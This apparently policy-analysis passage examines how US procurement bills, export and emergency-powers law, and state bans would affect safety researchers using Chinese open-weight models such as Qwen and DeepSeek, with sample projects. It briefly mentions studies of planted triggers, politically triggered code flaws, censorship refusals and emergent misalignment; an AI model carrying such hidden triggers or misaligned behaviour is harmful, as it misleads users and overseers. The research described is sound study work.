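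The probe makes predictions, so it probably meets the law's broad definition of AI. Whether it derives from Qwen is debatable. All its training data came from Qwen's activity, and its weights would be meaningless without Qwen, but it contains no part of Qwen and can't do anything Qwen does. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it. The methods listed here are fine-tuning, compression, distillation and merging, which all produce another working version of a model, or at least one that imitates it, and a probe is neither.

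Even if section 1651 didn't cover the probe, it would usually prevent the researcher from using it on the contract. To use the probe on a new statement, she has to run Qwen and record its activity again, and the section would ban Qwen itself from the contract. Whether the section covers the probe matters only when she isn't running Qwen, for example if she trained the probe with a private grant and later wants to analyse its saved weights for a defence project.

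| Model | Section 1532 now | Section 1651 | Does the text settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama | Probably banned | Banned | Yes |
| Safety team's fine-tune of Qwen | Allowed without guidance | Banned | Yes |
| American model trained partly on Qwen's outputs | Allowed | Depends on "material part" | No |
| Probe trained on Qwen's activity | Allowed without guidance | Can't be used with Qwen, but unclear on its own | Only when Qwen is running |

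All four answers concern Defense Department systems and contract work. The same researcher could use any of these models on a project with other funding, unless another rule applied.

The definition covers only AI models, so a spreadsheet of 5,000 interview passages labelled by Qwen doesn't count as a derivative model. But a contractor who had Qwen label the passages for a defence project would still break the ban, because she would be using Qwen itself to perform the contract.

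### When the maker of a derivative becomes a covered company

The Secretary's guidance can currently cover mostly Chinese companies and others on US government lists. Section 1651 would also let it cover any organisation that "produces or provides" a derivative of such a company's model.

Anysphere would fall under this definition because it built Composer 2 from Kimi. Amazon might too, since it provides the distilled versions of R1. Read literally, the definition might also cover a university whose safety researchers publish a fine-tuned Qwen on Hugging Face. It has no exception for research, free models or American organisations.

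Being a covered company wouldn't by itself stop an organisation from working for the Pentagon. The Secretary would first have to determine that its AI posed a risk to national security, which is unlikely for a university's experiment on bad medical advice. But the guidance can cover any AI that a covered company has developed, not just the derivative that brought the company under the definition. A cautious university lawyer might therefore ask a laboratory with defence contracts not to publish its modified Chinese models, although other researchers need them to check the results.

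### Records of a model's ancestry

Section 1652 of the same bill would require contractors to tell the Pentagon where their AI models come from, which is information needed to enforce any rule on derivatives. Before winning or renewing a contract for goods or services that use AI, a contractor would have to submit an *AI functional bill of materials*, a machine-readable inventory of the models, data and hardware involved. The inventory would list each model's name, version, supplier, origin, lineage and licence, and describe the data used to train or fine-tune it, including the data's country of origin. The contractor would have to be able to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

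This would help the Pentagon recognise a product like Composer 2 as partly Chinese. But contractors can only report what they know. A university using a closed American model can't tell whether the developer trained it on Qwen's answers, and the developer may not want to reveal that.

The inventory could be a burden for research groups that make many models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on each of two datasets and did each run twice, producing 48 fine-tuned models, not counting the copies saved during training. Section 1652 seems to be aimed at commercial products, and it repeatedly refers to models "in production". But a research contract is also a contract for services, and nothing in the section clearly excludes one.

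### Who could use the research exceptions

All four bills leave room for some research, but the exceptions differ in who controls them and what they allow.

| Bill | Who would grant the exception | Research purposes |
|---|---|---|
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | OMB would write exceptions into its standards for agencies | Security research |
| No Adversarial AI Act | OMB or Congress, though accounts differ | Research and testing |
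| China FIREWALL Act | Not reported, though OMB would write the rules | Security research |
| Section 1651 | The Secretary of Defense, case by case | Scientifically valid research, and evaluation or testing needed for national security |

PYMNTS reports that exemptions from the No Adversarial AI Act would come from Congress or OMB, while MeriTalk mentions approval from both. The difference matters because OMB could approve a batch of experiments in a week, but researchers couldn't realistically plan a project that needed its own vote in Congress.

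"Security research" is a narrow purpose. It should cover trying to jailbreak GLM-5.2 or searching for planted triggers in DeepSeek. It less clearly covers studying emergent misalignment. A researcher could argue that such work shows how fine-tuning makes models dangerous, but an official might consider it general machine learning research. A government doctor who wanted to use Qwen to sort patients' descriptions of pain would not qualify.

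Section 1651 would use the waiver already in section 1532. On paper, that waiver is broader than an exception in OMB's standards because the research needn't concern security, but the Secretary must approve each case. An OMB exception might work as a standing permission, which a security researcher at an agency could rely on without a separate decision from the department's leadership.

Section 1651 would probably greatly increase demand for waivers. In Dunivin's count for the first half of 2026, Qwen was about seven times as common as DeepSeek among papers that used a single model family. Those papers come from all of science and many countries, so the ratio for defence contractors may be quite different. A contractor repeating Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment now needs a waiver only for DeepSeek-V3.1, but under Section 1651 would also need one for Qwen3-235B. The bill adds no staff,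 deadline or application procedure for the extra requests.

An academic with a federal grant mostly wouldn't need these exceptions. The three stand-alone bills, as described, bind federal agencies, and section 1532 binds the Defense Department and its contractors. Section 1651 wouldn't change that. Section 1650 of the U.S. Senate bill supports this reading. It expressly includes people who supply AI under "a grant or cooperative agreement", which suggests the drafters would have mentioned grants elsewhere if they had meant to include them. A funder could still add a similar ban to its own grant conditions, and these exceptions might not apply to it.

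The main risk for grant-funded academics is losing access to Chinese models on government computers. A professor might have a grant from the National Science Foundation, which none of the bills would restrict, and run her experiments on a supercomputer at a national laboratory. If the China FIREWALL Act required the Energy Department to remove Chinese models from its systems, she could lose the use of Qwen there. The department would need an exception, so she would have to persuade the laboratory to seek one or move the experiment to her university's own cluster.

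## Could the US government stop people from downloading the weights?

The US government could make Chinese weights much harder to get, but it probably couldn't completely stop Americans from downloading them. Existing law gives officials strong powers over what American companies send to China and over their business with Chinese developers, but weaker and mostly untested powers over a researcher who downloads a free file. By early December 2026, the Trump administration had used none of these powers against downloads, and Congress had not passed a law forbidding them.

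### What an Entity List designation would change

The Entity List controls exports, so Americans need a licence to send a listed company certain goods, software or technology, but not to receive anything from it. Zhipu is on the list, but a researcher who downloads GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face sends Zhipu nothing that would need a licence, so the listing doesn't stop her. The Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI also got the weights from Hugging Face.

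Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) nevertheless reports that listing the Chinese laboratories would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". The rule wouldn't do that, but nervous companies might behave as if it did. After Commerce listed Huawei in 2019, the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then lifted the restriction within days when the department explained that the rules didn't require it.

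A listing would matter more to researchers who work with the developer. Suppose a researcher fixes a bug in Qwen's software. If Commerce had listed Alibaba, she might need a licence to email the unpublished fix to its engineers. She could post the fix publicly without a licence, because the export rules don't cover published software of this kind.

Listing DeepSeek would also bring it under the Pentagon's limits on university research, which already cover Alibaba and Zhipu. A listed developer would find it harder to buy American chips, which might delay its next model, but the weights it had already published would stay online.

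### Commerce's power over foreign technology

Commerce also has power over imports and use inside the United States, through its Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme. Under a 2019 executive order, it can prohibit Americans from acquiring, importing, installing or using information technology from companies under Chinese jurisdiction if it finds an unacceptable security risk. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official suggests using this power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs.

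The article gives two precedents. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services and its software had deep access to users' computers. In January 2025 the department prohibited certain Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars, whichever company made it.

Neither precedent fits downloaded weights well. The Kaspersky order stopped the company from selling and updating its software in the United States, but it didn't penalise people who kept using copies they already had. DeepSeek doesn't sell R1's weights or update them on a user's machine, and weights on an isolated computer can't access other systems. The car rule exempted open-source software that anyone may use, change and share, unless a company had modified it for its own products and kept the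 result private. If Commerce wrote a similar exemption for AI, R1 might qualify, though officials could object that weights aren't source code. Cursor's Composer 2 probably wouldn't qualify, since Anysphere built it privately from Kimi.

Commerce could still write a stricter rule. Its power extends to "use", so in theory a rule could cover a copy of Qwen on an offline university computer. According to Axios, in summer 2025 the department circulated draft rules inside the administration that used its authority over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-source models. This authority was presumably the ICTS power.

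### Emergency powers and the exemption for information

The ICTS programme gets its legal authority from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury relies on the same law for most of its sanctions.

Treasury sanctions on a developer would restrict more than an Entity List designation does. Americans generally couldn't pay the company, sign contracts with it or deal in its property. Under Kimi K3's licence, as the Just Security article describes it, a company that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, the developer. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, an American company of that size couldn't lawfully make that agreement.

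A free download is different because Congress added an exemption to the law in 1988 and widened it in 1994. The President may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The law's examples include publications, films, photographs and compact disks but not software, though Congress made clear that the list is incomplete.

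The Commerce Department's ICTS programme depends on IEEPA, so IEEPA's exemption for informational materials limits Commerce as well. In 2020, two federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok under emergency powers, reasoning that users' videos were informational materials. No appeals court settled the question, because President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021.

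The researcher's lawyer would argue that weights are a published file and that downloading them is like importing a compact disk. The government could answer that people use weights as a working part of a machine and don't read them for information. It could also cite the Treasury's sanctions rules for Iran, which don't extend the exemption for informational materials to exports of software controlled under American export law. No court appears to have decided which description fits a language model.

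IEEPA also requires that a foreign country or national have an interest in the property. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction certain self-running programs used by Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, because nobody could own or control them. DeepSeek can't recall R1's weights either, but it may still hold copyright in them, which the government could cite as a foreign interest.

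### Senator Hawley's import ban

Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a bill on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. The bill would prohibit importing AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. It defines technology to include software and has no exception for research.

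The bill borrows its penalties for illegal imports from export-control law. Someone who broke the ban wilfully could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Even if the violation wasn't wilful, the government could seek a civil penalty of $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was more. A separate part of the bill, about research with Chinese institutions, could bring fines of $100 million for companies. TechInformed cited that figure when it reported that the bill would prohibit Americans from downloading R1.

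That part could affect academics even more than the import ban. It would forbid Americans to do AI research with any Chinese university, laboratory or company. A university that did so could be fined up to $100 million and lose its federal grants and contracts, and it would be ineligible for new federal assistance for five years. An individual could be fined up to $1 million. The bill would also make the offence an aggravated felony under immigration law, so a professor with permanent residence could face deportation over a joint project with a colleague in Beijing.

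Hawley's bill never defines "importation", so it is less clear how its import ban would apply to downloads. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the US trade commission's power over imported "articles" covered physical goods and not digital data. The wording of Hawley's bill fits software better than "articles" does. But if Hugging Face delivers Qwen from a server in Virginia, the file doesn't cross a border when a researcher downloads it, and the person who first brought it into the country might be the only importer.

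The bill also doesn't ban possessing or using Chinese models, so a laboratory could apparently keep copies it downloaded before the deadline. Commerce would have 90 days after enactment to write regulations, which might settle some of these questions.

A matching ban on exports could apply to researchers who publish their own work. If a safety team put a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face, people in China could download it. Current export rules generally exempt published software, but the bill contains no such exemption.

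Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, concluded in February 2025 that the bill could effectively ban DeepSeek's models in the United States. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill would damage the American technical lead it was meant to protect. The bill has made no progress since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

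### Are weights a form of speech?

Any law against downloading weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts first considered whether code counts as speech when they heard disputes over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and officials told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing system violated his First Amendment rights. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a larger panel could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

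The government could still regulate programs after these victories. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program or deliberately linking to it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. Programmers write source code and other programmers can read it, but a training process sets the weights, and no one can read ideas in the numbers. The judges in *Bernstein* stressed that people can read source code and left open whether the same protection covers code that only a machine can read.

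Researchers use weights to communicate. When a safety team publishes a model that it has trained to misbehave, other scientists can check the team's claims on the model itself. Americans also have a right to receive ideas from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda.

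The closest recent case is *TikTok v. Garland*, which the Supreme Court decided on 17 January 2025. Congress had made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute or support TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. It applied a fairly lenient test, under which the government needs an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and may not restrict much more speech than necessary. The Court upheld the law because TikTok collected data on some 170 million American users and China might obtain it.

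A government lawyer could cite the Supreme Court's TikTok ruling to show that judges will accept a ban on foreign technology for security reasons. But the court upheld the TikTok law because of concerns about data collection, and R1 collects no data when it runs offline, so that reason wouldn't support a ban on weights. The government would need another reason, such as preventing cyberattacks, and a challenger would reply that a ban on American downloads doesn't take the model away from foreign criminals. If officials relied on the model's pro-Beijing answers, courts would probably see an attempt to suppress ideas and apply a much stricter test. The justices avoided basing their TikTok decision on fears of covert content manipulation, and they stressed that the decision was narrow.

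### The argument after Kimi K3

The legal questions became pressing in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 20 July Axios described four measures that officials had considered in 2025: Entity List designations, a security advisory, an order on companies that host Chinese models, and the Commerce rules. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked all four. Some of them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left, and supporters of the measures could now cite Kimi K3 as a new argument.

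Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the United States could sanction Chinese companies that had copied American models, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he later named "sanctions and Entity List designations" as possible responses to covert copying on an industrial scale. In the same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model but defended ordinary distillation and open models.

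On 22 July, nearly 200 start-ups and other companies wrote to President Trump and his officials through the new Little Tech Association. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, and for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", as quoted in HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. Suhail Doshi, the founder of one member company, predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and force the rest to pay Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. A White House official told reporters that talk of a ban was "baseless speculation".

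Larger companies followed on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike, the security company that had tested DeepSeek's code for politically triggered flaws. They conceded that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers find flaws in open models that the developer of a closed model might miss. The letter never mentions China. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including Amazon and OpenAI.

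OpenAI's signature surprised people because it and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that both companies were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies brought officials a new idea for banning open models every three to five months.

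Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publicly asked for a ban. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). He also told Axios that he had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with the administration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that his company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

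These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A company can lobby for limits on Chinese developers without asking the government to forbid downloads. But mandatory testing could amount to a ban on some models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting models onto the American market only if they pass tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of control. If Kimi K3 failed, or Moonshot refused to take part, Americans might lose lawful access to the model.

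Both sides also had money at stake. Chinese models put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model. Forlini writes that she didn't believe any of the companies' stated motives.

### The best case for each side

Hardly anyone has argued publicly for a ban on downloading, so the best case for one has to draw on arguments for narrower restrictions. The former State Department official writes in Just Security that code a Chinese model writes for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor, which makes a ban limited to sensitive uses hard to maintain. The longer American companies build on these models, the more it will cost to replace them, which favours an early ban. A ban could also create customers for American open models. In arguing for a wider ban on federal contractors, Senator Cotton's office called it "an unmistakable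 demand signal for American alternatives", and a general ban would send a stronger signal.

Supporters can also argue that a ban needn't stop every download to be effective. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. Few organisations can run a model that large themselves, so most Americans would have to use it through a hosting service, which the government can identify and fine.

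Opponents reply that a ban would not stop the people who do the most harm. Amodei, on behalf of Anthropic, argued that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, so stopping those businesses from using a model does nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons. A ban also wouldn't slow the Chinese military, which could use unpublished models. American start-ups would pay more than their foreign competitors, and researchers would have fewer models to test.

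The former State Department official also opposes a rushed ban, arguing that without published evidence it would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. The official recommends that the government first test Chinese models and publish the results, then restrict particular developers or uses. CAISI could run a regular testing programme for about $60 million a year, the official estimates.

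Based on the evidence from 2026, opponents of restricting downloads have the better argument. The strongest arguments for restriction concern large hosts and sensitive systems, which the government can regulate without banning a university from keeping a small Qwen model on an offline workstation.

### What the administration did

White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick debated the options for weeks, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The options included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers. After the technology companies protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

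In August the White House completed a framework for voluntary government review of closed models before release. The framework explicitly doesn't restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A consultant told Axios that officials were still separately negotiating restrictions on Chinese models.

| Option | Effect on someone who only downloads | Position in early December 2026 |
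|---|---|---|
| Entity List designations | None directly | An interagency panel approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms in June, but the administration held off |
| Security advisory | None directly, though her university might react | Three agencies published one on distillation in September |
| Order making hosts guarantee security and accept liability | Could lose American-hosted models, and perhaps downloads from Hugging Face | None announced |
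| Commerce rule on foreign technology | Depends on whether it covers hosting, downloading or use | None announced |
| Treasury sanctions | Possibly little, if weights count as informational materials | Threatened, but none reported against the main open-weight developers |

CTB with Zhou Zhou found in mid-October that the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy against distillation. A week later, China's commerce ministry objected to American sanctions on China's AI industry, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). But Reuters reported in November that US officials had still not taken punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

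In November the government issued rules to limit Chinese companies' remote access to the advanced American chips and servers they need to build new models, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Americans can still download the weights these companies have already published, but the companies may publish fewer new ones if the rules work.

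### Copies, mirrors and Hugging Face

A closed model is much easier to withdraw. On 12 June 2026 Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats the episode as proof that a government can revoke access to a leading model within days. Nobody could do the same to R1, because thousands of people and organisations hold their own copies, which DeepSeek can't switch off.

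The obvious place to enforce a ban would be Hugging Face, an American company. It could take down the official Qwen and DeepSeek pages within hours. It could also find exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that a computer calculates from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so this check would miss a fine-tuned or compressed Qwen under another name. To find those versions, the site would have to compare the weights themselves or test how each suspicious model behaved. It would also need a definition of a derivative, which drafters of procurement bills have already found difficult to write.

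If the order applied to everything Hugging Face distributes, it would also affect researchers abroad. For example, the University of British Columbia expressly allows its staff to download DeepSeek's weights, but the weights might no longer be available on the site. Hugging Face could instead block only visitors in the United States, but they could get around the block with software that disguises their location.

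People could still get the weights from ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, or directly from one another. To block these routes, the government would have to filter the internet in a way that American law doesn't generally provide for. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Chinese analysts agreed in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, though they have an interest in discouraging a ban.

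A ban would work better against the giant models that alarmed officials in July than against the small ones that safety researchers use most. Kimi K3 needs a rack of expensive hardware, while Haseeb and Tahir's 3-gigabyte Qwen model fits on a cheap memory stick.

University researchers would probably obey a ban even if it were easy to evade. They name their models in published papers, so an illegal download would be easy to discover, and their universities depend on federal money. A ban might therefore end most open academic work on new Chinese models in the United States. Laboratories might be allowed to keep their existing copies, as Kaspersky's customers were, but a new group trying to repeat an experiment would need to know whether it could legally accept a copy from a colleague. Hawley's bill would ban importing a Chinese model but not possessing one, so it might allow researchers to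 share copies within the country, while a Commerce rule against acquiring or using the model would prohibit that.

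## What can a safety researcher still do, and at what cost?

A safety researcher in the United States can usually still download Qwen and experiment on it. The clearest exception is at public universities in Texas, because the state's list of prohibited technologies names Alibaba, Qwen's developer. DeepSeek's models are banned more widely, including in work on defence contracts, on some Energy Department equipment and on several campuses. It is harder to establish how much these rules hinder research, because researchers have documented very few of the problems they cause.

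### Six questions, in order

Some rules apply to a person, others to a machine, a contract or a company. It helps to check them in a fixed order, because an early answer can make the later checks unnecessary.

1. Who employs the researcher? An employee of a Texas public university has to follow the state's list on every project, whoever funds it.
2. Who owns the machine and the network? A university or agency can restrict what runs on its equipment. A funder's condition may also stay with a machine after the project that paid for it has ended.
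3. Who pays for the project? Contracts tend to bring more restrictions than grants. A subcontractor should also look for terms that the main contractor has passed on.
4. Which company developed the model? Nearly every rule names DeepSeek. Texas and the Pentagon's 1260H list name Alibaba as well, but no rule described here names Google, which makes Gemma.
5. Is the model a derivative? The name on the download page may not reveal what its maker started from, so the researcher has to read the documentation.
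6. Where does the data go? A hosted service can bring data-security rules into play even if no ban covers the developer.

The researcher needs to ask the last three questions about every model in the experiment, including any that grades the answers. This section applies the test to four projects, using the rules published by early December 2026. It is not legal advice, and a written answer from the university or funder counts for more.

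### Four projects

| Project | Can it go ahead? | How certain is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| An independent researcher fine-tunes Qwen on a rented US server | Yes | Settled by text |
| A team at a Texas public university does the same on a campus cluster | Only with an exception | Likely |
| A lab studies DeepSeek R1 on graphics processors bought with Energy Department money | Only with authorisation | Likely under a contract, unclear under a grant |
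| A nonprofit compares Qwen with American models under a Defense Department contract | Yes, unless the contract forbids it | Likely |

The independent researcher has no employer to restrict her, and she pays for the work herself. The federal rules in force bind agencies, contractors and people who take certain public funds, so they don't cover her use of Alibaba's Qwen or of her fine-tuned derivative. The hosting company holds her data, but no Chinese company receives it. Qwen's licence may restrict her more than any ban does. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-3B, the size that Haseeb and Tahir used, for non-commercial research only, though it licenses most other Qwen2.5 sizes for commercial use.

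The first question decides the Texas case because the team works for the state, so the state's list applies even if a private foundation pays. The list names Alibaba but doesn't mention Qwen's weights, so a ban on using them is likely but not settled. If the Alibaba entry is read the way Texas A&M reads the DeepSeek entry, it would cover the weights, even offline, and probably the fine-tuned copy. It is unclear whether the team could avoid the ban by renting a server, since its members would still be doing state business. The team's best route is a research exception, though the University of Houston System's conditions for one seem to rule out a shared cluster.

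If the Energy Department's ban covers everything bought with its money, as Ewart and Nomura told University of Idaho employees, the lab could not run R1 on processors the department paid for, even if a foundation funded the new project and the machine was offline.

But Ewart and Nomura were summarising another organisation's rule, and the letter that Wilcox sent to Idaho National Laboratory's subcontractors doesn't mention equipment bought with Department of Energy money. The difference matters because a university usually owns the equipment it buys with a federal grant, whereas the government often owns what a contractor buys for it. The research exemption in the department's general AI policy leaves the DeepSeek ban in place. A lab with a grant should therefore find out from the department whether the ban applies to its equipment before installing R1. It could probably study Qwen instead,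 since both accounts of the ban name only DeepSeek.

For the nonprofit, the contract matters most. Section 1532, as AGORA reproduces it, doesn't prohibit the comparison unless the Secretary of Defense has issued guidance on Qwen, though a main contractor may have demanded a broader promise. Under the section's text, the nonprofit would clearly need a waiver to add R1 to the comparison or use a DeepSeek model to grade the answers. Buying access to Qwen from Alibaba would be riskier than downloading it, because the nonprofit would be paying a company on the 1260H list and sending it the contract's data.

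The nonprofit also has to be careful about which American models it chooses. Comparing Qwen with Claude could cause trouble because the Pentagon has reportedly banned Anthropic's AI. If section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill becomes law as drafted, it will ban Qwen from the contract as well.

### The documented effects are few

No published account appears to name a safety project that a ban on Chinese models stopped, moved or delayed. The closest case is the University of Idaho's order to delete DeepSeek models, which some employees had been using. Neither the order nor The Argonaut's report on it describes what the employees used the models for, which may have been experiments or just drafting emails.

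Minton postponed guidance on local copies at Washington University in St. Louis. A cautious researcher might have waited for it, but no one seems to have reported doing so. *Alignment Backfire*, the study of safety instructions in different languages, lost its first-choice Qwen model, but not because of a ban.

Harm might go unrecorded because researchers rarely write about experiments they abandoned. A team that is unsure of the rules may choose Gemma at the start and never mention Qwen. Texas added Alibaba to its list only in January 2026, so many of the affected projects would not have been published yet. Dunivin's worldwide count stops in June 2026 and could easily miss a sharp fall at Texas universities.

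Texas should have better evidence, because universities in the Texas A&M University System must report every exception to the Texas Cyber Command. The state could publish how many researchers received one, but the count would leave out people who decided not to apply and anyone who responded to a campus ban by running Qwen at home. Home use would fit Gomes's warning about unmonitored use, but nobody seems to have checked whether researchers do this.

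The size of the costs is therefore mostly a matter of inference from the rules and from how researchers work.

### Approvals and divided teams

Getting an exception is a small burden if a team applies months before it needs the model, but a much larger one in the middle of a project. Reviewers for AI conferences often ask authors to repeat an experiment on another model, and authors may have only a week or two to respond. A Texas team that needs the university president's approval to run Qwen would probably miss the deadline, while a competing team at a private university could start the run the same afternoon.

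Students have the most to lose from slow decisions. A doctoral student with one year of funding left may choose a less suitable model from the start rather than risk the wait.

Joint projects are awkward when the partners follow different rules. Suppose researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC), the University of North Dakota (UND) and Texas A&M want to compare R1, Qwen and Gemma. UBC allows downloaded weights. UND blocked DeepSeek on its devices and network in February 2025 and has asked staff and students not to use it with university-owned data, according to UND's *Advisory on Use of DeepSeek for Institutional Purposes* (2025). The UND team may therefore be unable to contribute its test questions for R1, even if R1 runs only in Canada. The Texas A&M team can probably run only Gemma without an exception.

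The Canadian team would run both Chinese models. Its partners could read the saved answers, because a file of answers isn't a model. But if a number looked wrong, they couldn't rerun the experiment themselves or look inside the model to see what had happened. Only one of the paper's three universities could check its most important results.

### Repeating published experiments

A researcher who can't use Qwen can't properly repeat someone else's experiment on it. She could look in Gemma for the attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in Qwen2.5-3B. Finding heads with the same effect would be good evidence that the result is general, but if she didn't find any, she couldn't tell whether the original result was wrong or Gemma was different.

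Replacing Qwen in a larger study also takes a lot of computing. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on 13 datasets meant to cause emergent misalignment and on harmless versions of 12 of them. A Texas team replacing the study's three Qwen models would have to fine-tune 75 new models, 25 for each replacement, and then generate and grade their answers.

### Auditing models that other people use

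No substitute helps with research about Chinese models themselves. Tests on Gemma won't tell Airbnb's customers how the company's Qwen models behave.

Testing one Chinese model doesn't necessarily show how another behaves either. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, also tested Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B on its 10,030 prompts about politically sensitive subjects. QwQ clearly refused only 13 times, mostly on prompts about the Tiananmen Square massacre, though this count doesn't rule out slanted answers. R1 showed much more censorship. A researcher allowed to use Alibaba's models but not DeepSeek's would therefore have got a misleading picture of R1.

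Auditors may also need to access the same model through more than one route. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight models from Chinese providers on questions about company reports. These models refused 18 of 23,736 attempts, while models from elsewhere refused none. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 also refused some questions when the researchers used its developer's own service, but it answered all 20 of the questions concerned through another route. The researchers could not have known that Kimi's refusals came from the service rather than the weights if they had been limited to one route.

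Government testers can continue this work, and can do it quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the American and British assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after Moonshot announced the model. But government testers choose subjects that matter to their governments. Academics can check the testers' results and study subjects they have neglected, if the academics can run the models.

### Random rewards and Qwen's mathematics

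Most safety researchers use Qwen to study language models in general, so they could replace it without much loss if other models behaved the same way. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) gives reason to doubt that other models do.

The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns to favour those that earn a reward. Normally a program checks each answer to a mathematics problem and rewards the correct ones. Shao and colleagues instead gave every answer a 50% chance of a reward, whether it was right or wrong. They then measured accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

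Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points after training with random rewards, which should have taught it nothing. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Before the training, its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Code appeared in about 65% of answers at first and in more than 90% after training with random rewards. The training apparently made the model write code more often without teaching it any mathematics.

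Shao and colleagues also retested two methods that other researchers had published for training models with little or no correct feedback. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on the others. Anyone who had tested them only on Qwen could have mistaken an effect specific to Qwen for a general improvement.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes three explanations:

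- Shao and colleagues blame *clipping*, a limit on how much one training step can change the probability of a word. The limit is proportional. If it is 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise by ten percentage points, but a word with a probability of 1% can rise by only 0.2. This can strengthen habits the model already has.
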